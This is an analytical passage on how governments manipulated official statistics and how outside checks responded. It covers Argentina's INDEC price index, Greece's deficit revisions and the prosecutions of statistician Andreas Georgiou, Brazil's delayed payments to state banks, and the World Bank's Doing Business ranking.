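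A hypothetical example shows how much such a rule can lower the index. If nine of ten equally weighted goods rise in price by 1 percent and the tenth rises by 30 percent, the average rise is 3.9 percent. If the office replaces the tenth price with an agreed one that rises by 2 percent, the average is 1.1 percent. With this rule, nobody has to work out which of thousands of prices to alter, which was the difficulty Bevacqua had described. Statisticians elsewhere also set extreme values aside, but they normally do so at both ends of the range and don't take replacement prices from a minister's department.

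Official prices rose by 0.3 percent in February 2007 and by 0.4 to 0.8 percent in each of the next four months. INDEC reported inflation of 8.5 percent for the whole year, down from 9.8 percent in 2006, while private economists estimated 17 to 22 percent, according to MercoPress' *The inflation data no one understands* (2008). The statisticians the government had removed estimated inflation at 22 percent.

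### Provinces, wages and private economists

Local agencies outside Moreno's control calculated their own price indices for Santa Fe and Rosario. Until 2007 these moved closely with the index for Greater Buenos Aires, but from then on they rose steadily faster. In a 2010 report, the University of Buenos Aires compared the national index with those of three provinces, Córdoba, Santa Fe and San Luis. The statistical fit between them (R², on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.67 before December 2006 and 0.35 from then until February 2010. Noise alone could weaken the fit, but the university also found that the gap in levels was too large to be explained by differences in method or in the products surveyed.

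The university also checked the index against INDEC's own wage data. Between March 2007 and April 2010, wages rose by 80 percent and official prices by 28 percent. If both figures were right, the buying power of the average wage would have risen by about 41 percent. The university saw no rise in productivity that could explain this.

In July 2009 President Fernández de Kirchner set up a commission of five public universities to examine INDEC. The commission finished its report a year later, but the government had still not published it eight months after that. GlobalCapital reported that four of the universities kept quiet because they depended on state money and feared retribution. The University of Buenos Aires, which had more autonomy, put its own report online, and a former INDEC director who taught there said that many of his colleagues regretted taking part.

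Private economists were easier to punish. In February 2011 Moreno wrote to more than half a dozen consultancies and gave them 48 hours to explain how they estimated inflation. He relied on a fair-trading law against misleading customers, and INDEC, whose figures they disputed, assessed their answers. Fines of 500,000 pesos followed (about $125,000 by the American Statistical Association's conversion). Bevacqua, who by then published her own index, received one. The association later described repeated fines and reported threats of prison. One firm stopped publishing within weeks, citing "unjust persecution". Several of these firms had no price survey and inferred inflation from other economic data, so their estimates for early 2011 ranged from 20 to 30 percent, compared with the official 10 percent.

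Few people negotiating wages seem to have relied on the official figure. In the same month, the education ministry agreed to raise teachers' pay by 30 percent, and unions allied to the government were negotiating rises of 20 to 30 percent. Researchers in the United States, whom Moreno could not fine, were also computing an Argentine index from prices on shops' websites.

### Censure and rebuilding

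The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires its members to supply reliable economic data, including price indexes. If a member doesn't, the Fund's board can set deadlines and then censure it. A censure carries no fine, but a member that still doesn't comply can lose access to the Fund's loans and eventually its vote. In 2013 the IMF censured Argentina, which the Wilson Center describes as the first such step against any member. The censure had little immediate effect, because Argentina had paid off its debt to the Fund in 2006 and was not seeking new loans, but it made it harder for the government to dismiss its critics as political opponents. In January 2014 INDEC introduced a new national index based on a newer survey of household spending, although Aragão and Linsi date the end of the manipulation to the change of government in December 2015.

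The new president, Mauricio Macri, declared a statistical emergency and brought Bevacqua back as INDEC's technical director. She left after about two months, and El Cronista reported that INDEC's new head, Jorge Todesca, admitted asking for her resignation. INDEC published no consumer price index from November 2015 to April 2016. When publication resumed, the index covered only Greater Buenos Aires and used a spending survey from 2004. The IMF then lifted its censure, and two years later it lent Argentina $50 billion. By then the official figures showed high inflation and a shrinking economy, and outsiders accepted them.

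### A former director's defence

Norberto Itzcovich, INDEC's technical director from 2009 and its director in 2014 and 2015, defends the institute's work in those years in *The case of INDEC in Argentina shows that statistical neutrality is an unachievable ideal* (2017). He argues that somebody always has to decide what to measure, and that this decision is political. The 1999 index, for example, included foreign trips and other goods priced in dollars at a time when the peso was pegged to the dollar, which kept measured inflation low. In his view, doubts about INDEC hardened once bond yields depended on the index and investors had money at stake. He writes that INDEC only adapted its methods to the country's circumstances, within international guidelines.

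Bondholders did want a higher figure, as did unions negotiating wages, so neither is a disinterested witness. But choosing a basket in advance is different from applying a rule that removes prices because they have risen. No change in the country's circumstances explains why the preliminary figure for January 2007 dropped within days of a change of staff. The agencies in Santa Fe and Rosario had calculated their indexes before the dispute began, and nothing suggests that they changed them to help bondholders. The education ministry had an incentive to believe that inflation was low if it could, since that would have justified a smaller pay rise.

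Itzcovich also defends the official poverty rate, which had fallen to 4.7 percent by early 2013. He calls it consistent with the measurements of the World Bank and the United Nations' economic commission for the region, and with falling unemployment and more generous benefits. Those last two changes surely did reduce poverty. But INDEC counted people as poor if their income fell below a line, and that line should rise with the cost of living. If it starts at 100 pesos and prices rise as in the example above, it should be 195 pesos after three years. With the false index, it would be only 133, and a family with 150 pesos would no longer be officially poor. International bodies usually work from national surveys and often from national prices, so their agreement may be less independent than it looks. Private analysts thought as many as one Argentine in three was poor.

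His complaints about the rebuilding are stronger, though they don't make the earlier figures any more accurate. Argentina had no official index for six months, and the one that followed relied on a spending survey more than ten years old.

### The courts

The criminal case against Moreno began in 2007, when a campaign group's lawyer filed a complaint after press reports about Bevacqua's dismissal. A judge cleared Moreno at one stage, but an appeals court reversed that decision. In August 2024 a federal court in Buenos Aires convicted Moreno and Paglieri and acquitted two lower-ranking employees. *Guillermo Moreno sentenced to three years in jail for INDEC data falsification* (Buenos Aires Times, 2024) reported that Moreno and Paglieri each received a suspended three-year sentence and a six-year ban from public office.

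The headline of that report overstates the verdict. The judges convicted Moreno of abusing his authority and of destroying or disabling public records. According to La Voz, they found that from Easter 2006 to January 2007 he had pressed officials to hand over data protected by statistical secrecy and to change the method of the index. In May 2025 the Court of Cassation, the highest federal criminal court below the Supreme Court, upheld the conviction but refused the prosecutors' request to add the charge of falsifying public documents. Moreno therefore says that the courts found him innocent of manipulating data. He has also argued that the trial covered only half a year and that prosecutors could not use it to judge INDEC's work under a whole government. He is right about the period, since the verdict concerns the pressure that led up to the takeover and largely does not address the figures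 of the following eight years.

Even this verdict may not stand. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Cassation, with two new judges on the panel, ruled two to one that the trial court had to reconsider whether too much time had passed to prosecute. Argentine law can pause the time limit while an accused person holds public office. One judge in the majority held that it pauses only if the accused could actually have used the office to obstruct the case (El Eco, *Casación ordenó revisar la prescripción de la causa contra Guillermo Moreno*, 2026). On 15 September the court rejected the prosecution's attempt to appeal to the Supreme Court (MDZ, *Casación rechazó un recurso fiscal y ahora un tribunal deberá revisar*). The July ruling did not acquit the two defendants or close the case, but the trial court must now decide the time-limit question again, nineteen years after the complaint.

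Bondholders had less success. When one sued over inflation-linked bonds, an administrative appeals court endorsed INDEC's figures for the second time, El Cronista reported.

### INDEC in 2026

INDEC still operates under its 1968 law. In July 2026 President Javier Milei's government said it was considering a law to protect the institute from manipulation, but its spokesman, Adrián Ravier, said this was only a proposal for now, according to El Día's *El Gobierno evalúa “blindar” el INDEC para evitar manipulaciones* (2026).

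The same government was in a dispute with INDEC's staff about an updated price index, which it had postponed. The institute's director, Marco Lavagna, had left. In August, INDEC workers said the government had been blocking the update for 184 days, as El Ancasti reported in *Trabajadores del INDEC cuestionan al Gobierno por frenar el nuevo cálculo*. In September, Milei publicly disparaged the institute's data on economic activity. Ravier then conceded that the methods needed updating but ruled out a change because an election year was close, according to Ámbito's *INDEC*.

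Nobody in these reports accuses INDEC of inventing prices. Official inflation was 2.1 percent in July 2026, and the City of Buenos Aires published a considerably higher figure for its own residents. A one-month gap between indexes that cover different places is weak evidence of manipulation, whereas the gap after 2007 lasted for years. Still, if politicians stopped the statisticians from publishing the new index, the delay is interference by the test that Aragão and Linsi borrow from Kenneth Prewitt. The government has a reasonable reply, that voters would also distrust a change of method just before an election, but it would be more convincing if the government had let INDEC choose the date.

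### Why exposure did not end it

The secrecy law and the staff who invoked it delayed the manipulation by about eight months. The law seems to have helped because it turned a disagreement with a powerful official into a question of what the technicians were legally allowed to do. The cross-checks and the secure computer system also helped, because they forced Moreno to win over many people instead of one. But these protections worked only against an outsider, and once the government had appointed the managers, those managers could order the caps in the software themselves.

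INDEC's senior staff lacked protection from removal. The president could replace the head of the price index by decree, a week before she was due to publish an unwelcome figure. In the terms of the supervisor model, the law penalized officials for giving in but did not protect those who refused. Pok later won a case against the state over her removal, but it dates from 2012, when others had been running her survey for years. The criminal courts took even longer, and the prospect of a suspended sentence in 2024 would probably not have deterred an official deciding whether to comply in 2007.

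The provincial indexes, the university report, the private estimates and the IMF all showed that the official figure was wrong, but it took an election to restore an accurate one. Exposing the false figure did reduce its influence. Unions and ministries could ignore it when they set wages, and voters could compare it with what they paid in shops. Bondholders could not ignore it, because their contracts used the official index, so the state owed them 133 pesos instead of 195 whether or not anyone believed the figure. A contract that switched to a provincial index whenever the two differed too much would have removed most of the state's gain, but it would also have given the government a reason to put pressure on the provinces.

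## Greece's deficit figures and the prosecution of the statistician who corrected them

In Argentina, nobody outside the government could stop a false price index from being the official one, but Greece's deficit figures had to pass a check by an outside office. Like every member of the European Union, Greece reports its deficit and debt twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which is part of the EU's executive, the European Commission. Eurostat questions the figures and can publish them with a reservation, a public warning that it doubts them. This check failed before Greece joined the euro and again in 2009. It has worked since November 2010, but the statistician who corrected the figures spent some fifteen years defending himself in Greek courts.

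### The 3 percent limit

The EU treaty requires member states to avoid excessive deficits, and a protocol sets the limits at 3 percent of national income for a year's deficit and 60 percent for the total debt. The deficit is the combined net borrowing of central, regional and local government and the social security funds. Countries had to meet the deficit limit to adopt the euro. A country that broke it afterwards faced instructions to cut its budget and, in principle, fines.

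Greece wanted to join the euro partly to borrow at interest rates close to Germany's. It joined in 2001, having reported a deficit of 1.8 percent of GDP for 1999. Eurostat (2004) later put the 1999 deficit at 3.4 percent.

In the earlier worked example, the agent earned the same reward for every unit he reported. Under a limit such as the EU's 3 percent ceiling on deficits, most of the reward comes from getting below the limit. A country with a deficit of 3.4 percent gains a great deal by reporting half a point less, while a country at 9 percent gains little. Aragão and Linsi cite several statistical studies suggesting that the EU's limits gave governments more reason to manipulate their accounts, and Greece was only the best-known case.

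The European Commission supplies the official data for judging whether a country has broken the deficit limit, but it gets them from questionnaires that national authorities fill in. In 2004 Eurostat, the Commission's statistical office, could discuss the answers with those authorities and recommend a different accounting treatment, but it had no legal power to audit the underlying accounts.

### The revisions of 2004

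A new Greek government took office in March 2004 and immediately ordered an audit of the public finances. By September it had raised the reported deficit for 2003 from 1.7 to 4.6 percent of national income, and the deficits for 2000 through 2002 by more than two percentage points each.

| Percent of national income | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit reported in March 2004 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
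| Military spending left out | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Social security surplus overstated | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Tax revenue overestimated | – | – | – | 0.9 |
| Payments from the EU | – | – | – | 0.3 |
| Payments from the Postal Bank reclassified | – | – | – | 0.2 |
| Interest left out | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deficit reported in September 2004 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

Military spending, social security and taxes account for almost 90 percent of the revisions. Eurostat then reviewed the years that had decided Greece's entry to the euro and found deficits of 6.6 percent for 1997 (Greece had reported 4.0), 4.3 percent for 1998 (reported as 2.5) and 3.4 percent for 1999 (reported as 1.8). In November 2004 the finance minister, Giorgos Alogoskoufis, admitted that the deficit had not been below 3 percent in any year since 1999. According to DW's *Greece Admits Breaking Rules* (2004),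 Commission officials said that Greece's membership of the euro was not in question.

Alogoskoufis had his own interest in the revision, because large deficits in its predecessor's years make a new government's record look better. The treatment of weapons purchases could have served this interest. Eurostat had asked Greece to record them on delivery, but the Greek authorities replied that they had no data on deliveries, so the revised accounts for 1997 to 1999 recorded them when the state paid. Where payment came first, this moved spending into earlier years. The revisions as a whole are still credible because Eurostat had been questioning Greece about military spending, social security and taxes for years before the change of government.

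It is harder to say how much of the earlier error was deliberate. Eurostat's report mostly describes the old data as "incomplete", which could mean concealment or poor bookkeeping. Some of the details look bad. The IMF had higher figures for debts the state had taken over than Greece had sent to Eurostat, which the Greek authorities attributed partly to different definitions of the public sector. When Eurostat asked in late October 2004 whether an error in the debt figures for 2000 to 2003 had also affected earlier years, they replied that they believed it had not. On 19 November they confirmed that the same error had left out €949 million of debt in 1997 and almost €2 billion in 1998. Such reluctance can be a sign of intent, but these officials worked for a government that had no reason to protect the old figures, so disorganization seems at least as likely an explanation.

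### Why the problems survived

Eurostat had discussed statistical problems with the Greek authorities far more often than with any other member state's, and had repeatedly attached reservations to their figures. In 2002 it had forced them to count certain bonds as government debt and to include DEKA, a state-owned company, in the government's accounts. But it could challenge only what appeared in the tables and correspondence. In December 2004 the European Commission (2004) acknowledged weaknesses in Eurostat's work and in the EU's reporting system, as well as in Greece.

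The Commission sought stronger powers for Eurostat in 2005, but the member states agreed only to limited visits that fell well short of audits. Each state was a principal that relied on the others' figures and wanted them checked, but it was also an agent whose own accounts an auditor could inspect.

Greece's national statistical service remained part of the finance ministry and depended on the ministry's General Accounting Office for much of its data. The government that had exposed its predecessor now had to report its own deficits. In March 2005, the Greek Ministry of Economy and Finance (2005) told the Commission that Eurostat's report had confirmed the "final settlement of long-standing open questions".

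Eurostat kept finding errors in Greece's accounts. One involved DEKA, which received money from the state budget in 2003 and 2004. The accounts included these payments in DEKA's income but left them out of the budget balance. If the state moves €100 from one account to another and records only the receipt, it appears €100 better off. Eurostat had this entry corrected, but the ministry still controlled the others.

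### From 2 percent to 15.4 percent

The early figures for Greece's 2009 deficit were forecasts, though people often describe the deficit as if Greece had reported 2 percent and concealed the other 13 points.

| Date of figure | Deficit for 2009, percent of national income | What the figure was |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2008 | 2.0 | Budget target |
| April 2009 | 3.7 | Forecast sent to Eurostat |
| 21 October 2009 | 12.5 | Forecast by a new government |
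| End of 2009 | 12.7 | Updated estimate |
| April 2010 | 13.6 | First reported outcome |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | Corrected outcome |

Greece's governing party lost the election of 4 October 2009. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)1* (2010) recounts that the outgoing government sent Eurostat a complete set of tables on 2 October and the new government sent a different set on 21 October. The second set raised the deficit for 2008, a year that was already over, from 5.0 to 7.7 percent of GDP. By November 2010 that figure had risen to 9.4 percent.

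The figures for 2008 help to separate the causes. In April 2009 the government reported a deficit of 5.0 percent for 2008 and forecast that it would fall by 1.3 points, to 3.7 percent, in 2009. The final 2009 deficit was 11.7 points higher than that forecast. Of this gap, 4.4 points already existed in 2008 but were missing from the accounts, 6.0 points came from growth in the deficit during 2009, and 1.3 points were the forecast improvement that did not happen.

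The 6.0 points were real borrowing. Tax revenue fell because Greece was in recession, and the government overspent in an election year. Ministers may have known by the summer that their forecast was unrealistic, in which case they misled the public by keeping to it. Still, a dishonest forecast is different from a false record of the past, and the statisticians had no part in the forecast.

The 4.4 points do concern how a completed year was measured, and weak capacity and deceit are hard to tell apart here. Hospitals had run up unpaid bills whose total nobody knew. The social security funds supplied poor data, and the accounts left out loss-making public companies that belonged in them. The European Commission blamed technical weaknesses in the statistical service and the offices that supplied its data. It also blamed unclear responsibilities and missing documentation, which left the figures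 open to political pressure.

A single interest payment provides the best evidence of deceit and a clear example of tampering with a measurer's inputs. According to an annex to the Commission's report, quoted in *The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it*, the ministry's debt directorate sent its superiors the correct figure, €495 million, in April 2009. The superiors passed €45 million to the statistical service, which reduced the deficit for 2008. Eurostat called this misreporting and ruled out a dispute over method. A typing error is conceivable, since dropping the 9 from 495 gives 45, but the same ministry had the correct figure for six months.

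However, the missing €450 million was about 0.2 percent of national income, less than a twentieth of the 4.4 percentage points by which the reported 2008 deficit was too low. Some of the other errors may also have been deliberate, but nobody has shown how many.

The new government also interfered, but to raise the reported deficit. According to the European Commission, the finance ministry instructed officials to add about €2.5 billion of unpaid hospital bills to the 2008 deficit, although nobody had established the total or shown that it all belonged in that year. The statistical service objected. The bills were real, but recording them all in 2008 attributed them to the previous government. Within about six months, the same statisticians had received a figure that was too low from one government and an unjustified entry from the next.

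### New rules and the first fines

The EU tightened its rules after each crisis. In 2005 it adopted the European Statistics Code of Practice, whose first principle is professional independence. Under indicator 1.4 of that principle, the head of a statistical office alone decides on its methods and on the content and timing of its releases, so a government that wants a different deficit figure cannot claim a right to influence it. *The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it* describes the code as a considerable advance on the United Nations' 1994 principles, which did not mention professional independence by name, but criticizes it for still allowing ministers to see figures before the public does.

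In 2009 the EU passed a regulation on statistics, which has more force than a code because it is law and takes precedence over national law. A 2015 amendment strengthened it by protecting heads of statistical offices more explicitly against political interference in their methods and releases, and against dismissal for reasons that would compromise their independence.

After the second Greek crisis, the member states gave Eurostat much of the power they had withheld in 2005. From July 2010 it could visit a country where it suspected serious problems and inspect the accounts of government bodies at every level, from ministries to towns and social security funds. Inspectors could now see the original figures, even if officials had changed them before they reached the statisticians. Greece also took its statistical service out of the finance ministry that year and made it an independent body,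 the Hellenic Statistical Authority (ELSTAT).

Since the end of 2011 the EU has also been able to fine euro-area countries up to 0.2 percent of national income for misreporting their deficit or debt, intentionally or through serious negligence. Greece never paid such a fine, because the rule came too late. In 2015 Spain became the first country to pay, with a fine of just under €19 million, after the region of Valencia had left years of health spending out of its accounts. Austria was fined about €27 million in 2018 for misreported debts in the province of Salzburg.

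These are small sums for a national treasury. Spain's national income was a little over €1 trillion, so the maximum fine would have been about €2 billion, more than a hundred times what it paid. The officials responsible in Valencia did not pay the fine personally, and it probably did more to make the national government monitor its regions than to deter regional accountants. The EU did at least protect Eurostat, which detects misreporting, before it raised the penalty, and the worked example supports that order. No single member state can dismiss Eurostat's staff or cut its budget, although the governments together set its powers, as they showed in 2005.

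### The cases against Andreas Georgiou

Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had spent about two decades at the IMF, took over ELSTAT in August 2010. In November he sent Eurostat corrected figures for 2006 to 2009, including the deficit of 15.4 percent. Eurostat published them without the reservations it had attached to earlier Greek figures.

Greek prosecutors opened an investigation in September 2011, after members of ELSTAT's own board accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit. The Economist's *Significant figure* reported alleged damages of €171 billion, on the theory that his figure had forced Greece to accept a rescue loan. Judges reviewed the charge three times and each time decided there was no case to try. The Supreme Court annulled their first decision, from 2015, and in May 2018 it annulled the second. The American Statistical Association (2018) called the May ruling an injustice.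 That September an appeals prosecutor, Stelios Kostarelos, again recommended a trial on felony charges, as in.gr's *Third trial possible for former Hellenic Statistical Authority chief Georgiou* (2018) reported. The judges rejected his recommendation in February 2019, and this time the decision stood.

In a second case, prosecutors accused Georgiou of breaching his duty by keeping his IMF post for some months after joining ELSTAT, failing to convene its board, and sending the November 2010 figures to Eurostat without a board vote. A court acquitted him of all charges in December 2016, according to Greek Reporter's *Former ELSTAT chief Georgiou acquitted for criminal breach of duty* (2016). A prosecutor had the case retried, and in August 2017 an appeals court convicted him of sending the figures without a vote. It gave him a two-year suspended sentence, and the Supreme Court rejected his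 appeal in 2018.

The court convicted Georgiou for doing what the Code of Practice required. If the head of the office alone decides what a release contains, the board does not get a vote on it. His lawyers asked the Greek Supreme Court to refer the meaning of the code to the EU's Court of Justice, but the Supreme Court declined without giving reasons. For this reason, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in March 2023 that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial. The Greek government challenged the ruling in June and withdrew its challenge in July (Amstat News, 2023).

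A former head of the national accounts also sued Georgiou for slander, after he publicly defended his own figures and criticized the earlier ones. Greek law recognizes "simple slander", which covers true statements that damage someone's reputation. A court found against him in 2017, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021. The Supreme Court annulled the appeals court's decision in May 2023, and the plaintiff later dropped the suit, according to *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT's Andreas Georgiou continues*, a 2024 article on the website of the economist Miranda Xafa.

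The conviction over the board vote remained. The Supreme Court agreed in 2025 to reopen the case, and *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025) reports that in September one of the court's prosecutors recommended annulling the conviction. On 14 September 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported that the court had done so. bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) described the ruling as an acquittal that ended the prosecution.

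### The critics' case and Eurostat's answer

The main accuser was Zoe Georganta, an academic on ELSTAT's board. According to Greek Reporter, she claimed that Georgiou had acted with Eurostat to misrepresent the deficit and so make decisions on the Greek rescue loans easier. Another board member, Nikos Logothetis, supported her. The critics objected in particular that Georgiou had moved loss-making public companies into the government's accounts without studying them properly. In a December 2014 speech, a month before he became prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, leader of the left-wing party Syriza, asked why ELSTAT had "really" inflated the deficit.

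The suspicion had some basis. Georgiou came from the IMF, one of Greece's lenders, and got the job at a time of strong international pressure. The Commission, which includes Eurostat, represented the other lenders. A high deficit figure is useful to lenders who want a country to cut its spending. Eurostat had also accepted Greek figures that were far too low, so it might have preferred to err on the high side next time. If outsiders had dictated the number, that would matter a good deal under Kenneth Prewitt's test of interference.

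The most serious charge against Georgiou is that his revision forced Greece to ask for its first rescue loan, but the dates rule this out. Greece agreed to the loan in May 2010, three months before he took over and six months before he published his figure. The reported deficit was already 13.6 percent and had alarmed lenders months before he added 1.8 points. His revision may have strengthened the case for further austerity.

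Under the EU accounting rules of the time, which applied to every member state, a public company belonged in the government's accounts if its sales covered less than half of its production costs. People can reasonably disagree about individual companies near that threshold, and perhaps about how carefully ELSTAT examined them. Eurostat answered that ELSTAT had applied the common rules, and it has accepted the resulting figures ever since. In October 2026 it again approved Greece's data without reservation, as it had done since November 2010, according to Euro2day's *Eurostat*.

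The behaviour of later Greek governments is useful evidence for anyone who rejects Eurostat's approval because they consider it part of the plot. Syriza had a strong motive to prove that the deficit was inflated, and in office it had access to the records. Yet in August 2017 its finance minister, Euclid Tsakalotos, said that nobody disputed the quality of the statistics, "and definitely not" the Greek government, as Protothema's *Tsakalotos government doesn't question data on which its program was based on* (2017) reported. His government depended on loans whose terms rested on those statistics, so it could hardly have said otherwise in public, but it also never produced a lower figure that other statisticians could check.

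The critics have a better argument about procedure. If one person decides a country's deficit figure, a government needs to control only that person, much as Argentina's government gained control of its price index by replacing the people in charge. Requiring a board vote would add an obstacle, but it would also give every member a chance to block an unwelcome figure, and members who owe their seats to politicians might well use it. Eurostat already provided an outside check on Greece's chief statistician and could judge the figures against common rules, whereas a board vote would show only what the majority preferred. Whatever the merits of a board, a suspended prison sentence was an inappropriate way to resolve a conflict between Greek and European rules over who approves a release.

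### An accepted number and an exposed statistician

Eurostat could protect the deficit figures because Greece had to submit them for its review. If a later Greek government had forced ELSTAT to publish a lower deficit, Eurostat could have inspected the accounts and rejected the figure, and lenders would have believed Eurostat. Eurostat had no comparable power over Greece's courts. The European Court of Human Rights could rule in Georgiou's favour only after he had lost in the Greek courts, and even then it could find only that his trial had been unfair. The Greek Supreme Court still had to overturn the conviction.

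Eurostat could confirm that the 15.4 percent figure was correct, but this did little to help him in the breach-of-duty case, because the prosecutors didn't need to show that the figure was wrong. Tsakalotos relied on this distinction when he said the verdict concerned only a minor point of process. A statistician can therefore be prosecuted over how he published his figures even if they are all correct.

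Outside support may even have made Georgiou more of a target at home, since anyone who already believed that he worked for the lenders would see their praise as confirmation. When the Commission defended him in August 2016, government sources in Athens said that it wanted to "protect its man", according to Protothema's *EC blatant intervention over former ELSTAT head causes political turmoil in Greece* (2016).

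A Greek minister also could not have ordered the courts to drop the cases without damaging judicial independence. The cases came from board members, a former colleague, prosecutors and judges. Politicians did encourage the accusations, and more than one party found it convenient to blame a statistician for the crisis, but the campaign could continue without anyone directing all of it. Unlike the head of Argentina's price index, Georgiou served his full five-year term, so the laws on appointment and dismissal worked as intended. However, those laws did not cover his legal bills or protect his reputation or liberty.

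In the supervisor model, Eurostat's audits made false reporting riskier but did not make honest reporting safer. This seems to have been enough to protect Greece's figures, since they kept passing inspection throughout the prosecution. The effect on statisticians is harder to observe. Some able ones may have decided not to apply for the post, and others may have become more careful about publicly calling earlier figures false, the kind of statement that led to the slander suit.

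As one remedy, the state could pay a chief statistician's legal costs and bar prosecutions over methods and releases that Eurostat has accepted. This immunity would have to exclude bribery and knowing falsification, or it would protect a chief statistician who helped a government deceive Eurostat. It would have prevented the case over the board vote, because the only disputed act was releasing figures that Eurostat had accepted.

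## Three more tests of outside checks: Brazil, the World Bank and the United States

Greece's deficit figures have held up since 2010 because Eurostat is independent of the Greek government and can refuse to accept them. Few official measures have an outside check this strong. When Brazil's government left spending out of its reported deficit, a domestic audit court with close ties to Congress objected. The World Bank ranked countries that were also its shareholders. In the United States, no outside body approves the employment figures, so when the president dismissed the official in charge of them in 2025, their protection depended on domestic law and the statisticians' own procedures.

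### Brazil's unpaid bills to its own banks

In the early 2010s Brazil's economy slowed. President Dilma Rousseff wanted to spend more to revive it, but she faced an election in 2014 and wanted the public finances, including the debt figure, to look healthy. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff had argued in an influential 2010 paper that developing countries should keep their debt below 60 percent of national income. Brazil's debt exceeded that limit every year from 2008 to 2012 under the IMF's method, but only in 2009 under the central bank's. Most of the difference came from treasury bonds that the central bank holds and uses to absorb spare cash from the banking system. The IMF counted all of these bonds, which came to 20.6 percent of national income in 2012. The central bank counted only the cash-absorbing operations, which came to 11.9 percent.

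The finance minister, Guido Mantega, wrote to the IMF's head, Christine Lagarde, to ask the IMF to change its figure. Aragão and Linsi, who obtained the letter through a freedom of information request, consider his argument valid. But Mantega had no power over what the IMF published. The IMF discussed his argument in an appendix to a report on Brazil but kept its own figure, which most investors continued to use.

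The government had more success with the deficit. State-owned banks paid out many federal benefits on the treasury's behalf. Caixa Econômica Federal paid unemployment benefit and Bolsa Família, a cash grant to poor families. The treasury was supposed to reimburse the banks promptly, but it had no formal obligation to do so. Under Arno Augustin, who ran the treasury from 2007 to January 2015, the unpaid bills piled up. Brazil measured its deficit by cash paid out, so a benefit a family had already received did not count until the treasury repaid the bank. The unpaid sum did not count as public debt either, because the bank was technically providing a service. Brazilians called these delays *pedaladas*, or pedalling.

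The name fits because the government must keep increasing the unpaid amount to hold the reported deficit down. Suppose a government takes in 100 and spends 105 every year, some of it through a bank. If it leaves 3 unpaid at the end of the first year, it reports a deficit of 2 instead of 5. In the second year it has to pay that 3, so leaving another 3 unpaid only brings the deficit back to 5. To report 2 again, it must owe the bank 6 at the end of the second year and 9 at the end of the third. If it instead repays the 6 in the third year and delays no new payments, it reports a deficit of 11.

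Brazil's real arrears grew gradually from 2008 and steeply from 2012 to 2014, peaking at less than 0.8 percent of national income. This was gaming rather than tampering, and the delayed payments even appeared in more detailed official accounts. But the headline figures omitted them, which was enough to keep them out of public debate for a while.

### Enforcement or politics

The Federal Court of Auditors examines the government's accounts each year on behalf of Congress, and legislators choose six of its nine members. In October 2015 the court rejected the accounts for 2014. Brazil's fiscal responsibility law forbids the federal government to borrow from banks it controls, and the auditors held that leaving such a bank unpaid for months amounts to borrowing from it. They needed to show only that the government had broken a rule in producing the published deficit, not that the figure was false.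 An auditor can catch gaming this way if a law already prohibits the conduct. Without Brazil's law, the payment delays would have been an unattractive but permissible way to manage cash.

Rousseff's defenders replied that earlier governments had also paid the banks late without being punished. Her critics answered that those arrears had been brief, whereas hers were a deliberate policy. The growth of the arrears supports the critics, because a treasury that is just slow to pay its bills would not normally fall further behind for three years before and during an election.

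But the defenders have a point about what happened next. Rousseff narrowly won re-election in 2014, and then her popularity and her support in Congress collapsed. According to Aragão and Linsi, the opposition looked for legal grounds to remove her, and the auditors' decision gave it an opening. In August 2016 the Senate removed her from office, formally for similar delays in 2015 and for spending decrees that Congress had not approved. The auditors may well have been right about the law, even if the senators who used their finding mostly wanted to get rid of her.

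Such a penalty depends on votes in Congress. A president with a secure majority would probably have survived the same audit, and Augustin had little reason in 2012 to expect Rousseff to lose hers. Nelson Barbosa, who became Rousseff's finance minister in late 2015, told Aragão and Linsi that the consequences in court, in higher interest rates and in lost credibility had been out of proportion to the sums involved. Even if he is right, a penalty that is so uncertain beforehand does little to deter officials.

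### A ranking owned by the countries it ranked

From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, a yearly report on how easy each country's regulations made it to start a company, get credit, pay taxes and so on. It eventually ranked 190 countries. The Bank collected most of the data from local lawyers, accountants and officials. Governments advertised a good rank to investors, and some made it a policy goal. These governments also own the Bank and supply its capital, and some paid it for advice on improving their business regulations, so the governments being ranked had a say over the Bank's money.

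Aragão and Linsi mention an earlier controversy over Chile's position in the ranking. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, suggested in an interview that changes in method had unfairly lowered Chile's rank under a left-wing president. He soon withdrew the suggestion of political motives. But the changes in method did move Chile's rank, and a reader of the headline figure could easily have mistaken this for a change in Chilean regulation.

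In June 2020, Bank employees reported irregularities in the data internally. The Bank paused publication and reviewed the figures, and in December it announced corrections. China's rank in the 2018 edition should have been 85th instead of 78th. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should have been 63rd instead of 62nd. Azerbaijan should have been 28th instead of 34th, so the change to its data had hurt its rank.

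The Bank's board hired the American law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. The firm's report, which the Bank released in September 2021, described repeated complaints by Chinese officials about their country's rank while the Bank was seeking more capital from its members. A draft of the 2018 edition put China at 85th, down from 78th the year before. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, explored changes to the method that would improve China's rank. According to the investigators, Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, and Simeon Djankov, one of the ranking's founders, then pressed the staff to change particular data points. The staff altered China's answers on starting a business, borrowers' and lenders' legal rights, and taxes, and the published rank was 78th.

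The report found that, for the 2020 edition, Djankov had asked staff to alter Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would overtake Jordan as the most improved. It also described employees who feared retaliation if they objected. These employees had far more job security than the average worker, and their employer was an international organization that no single government controls.

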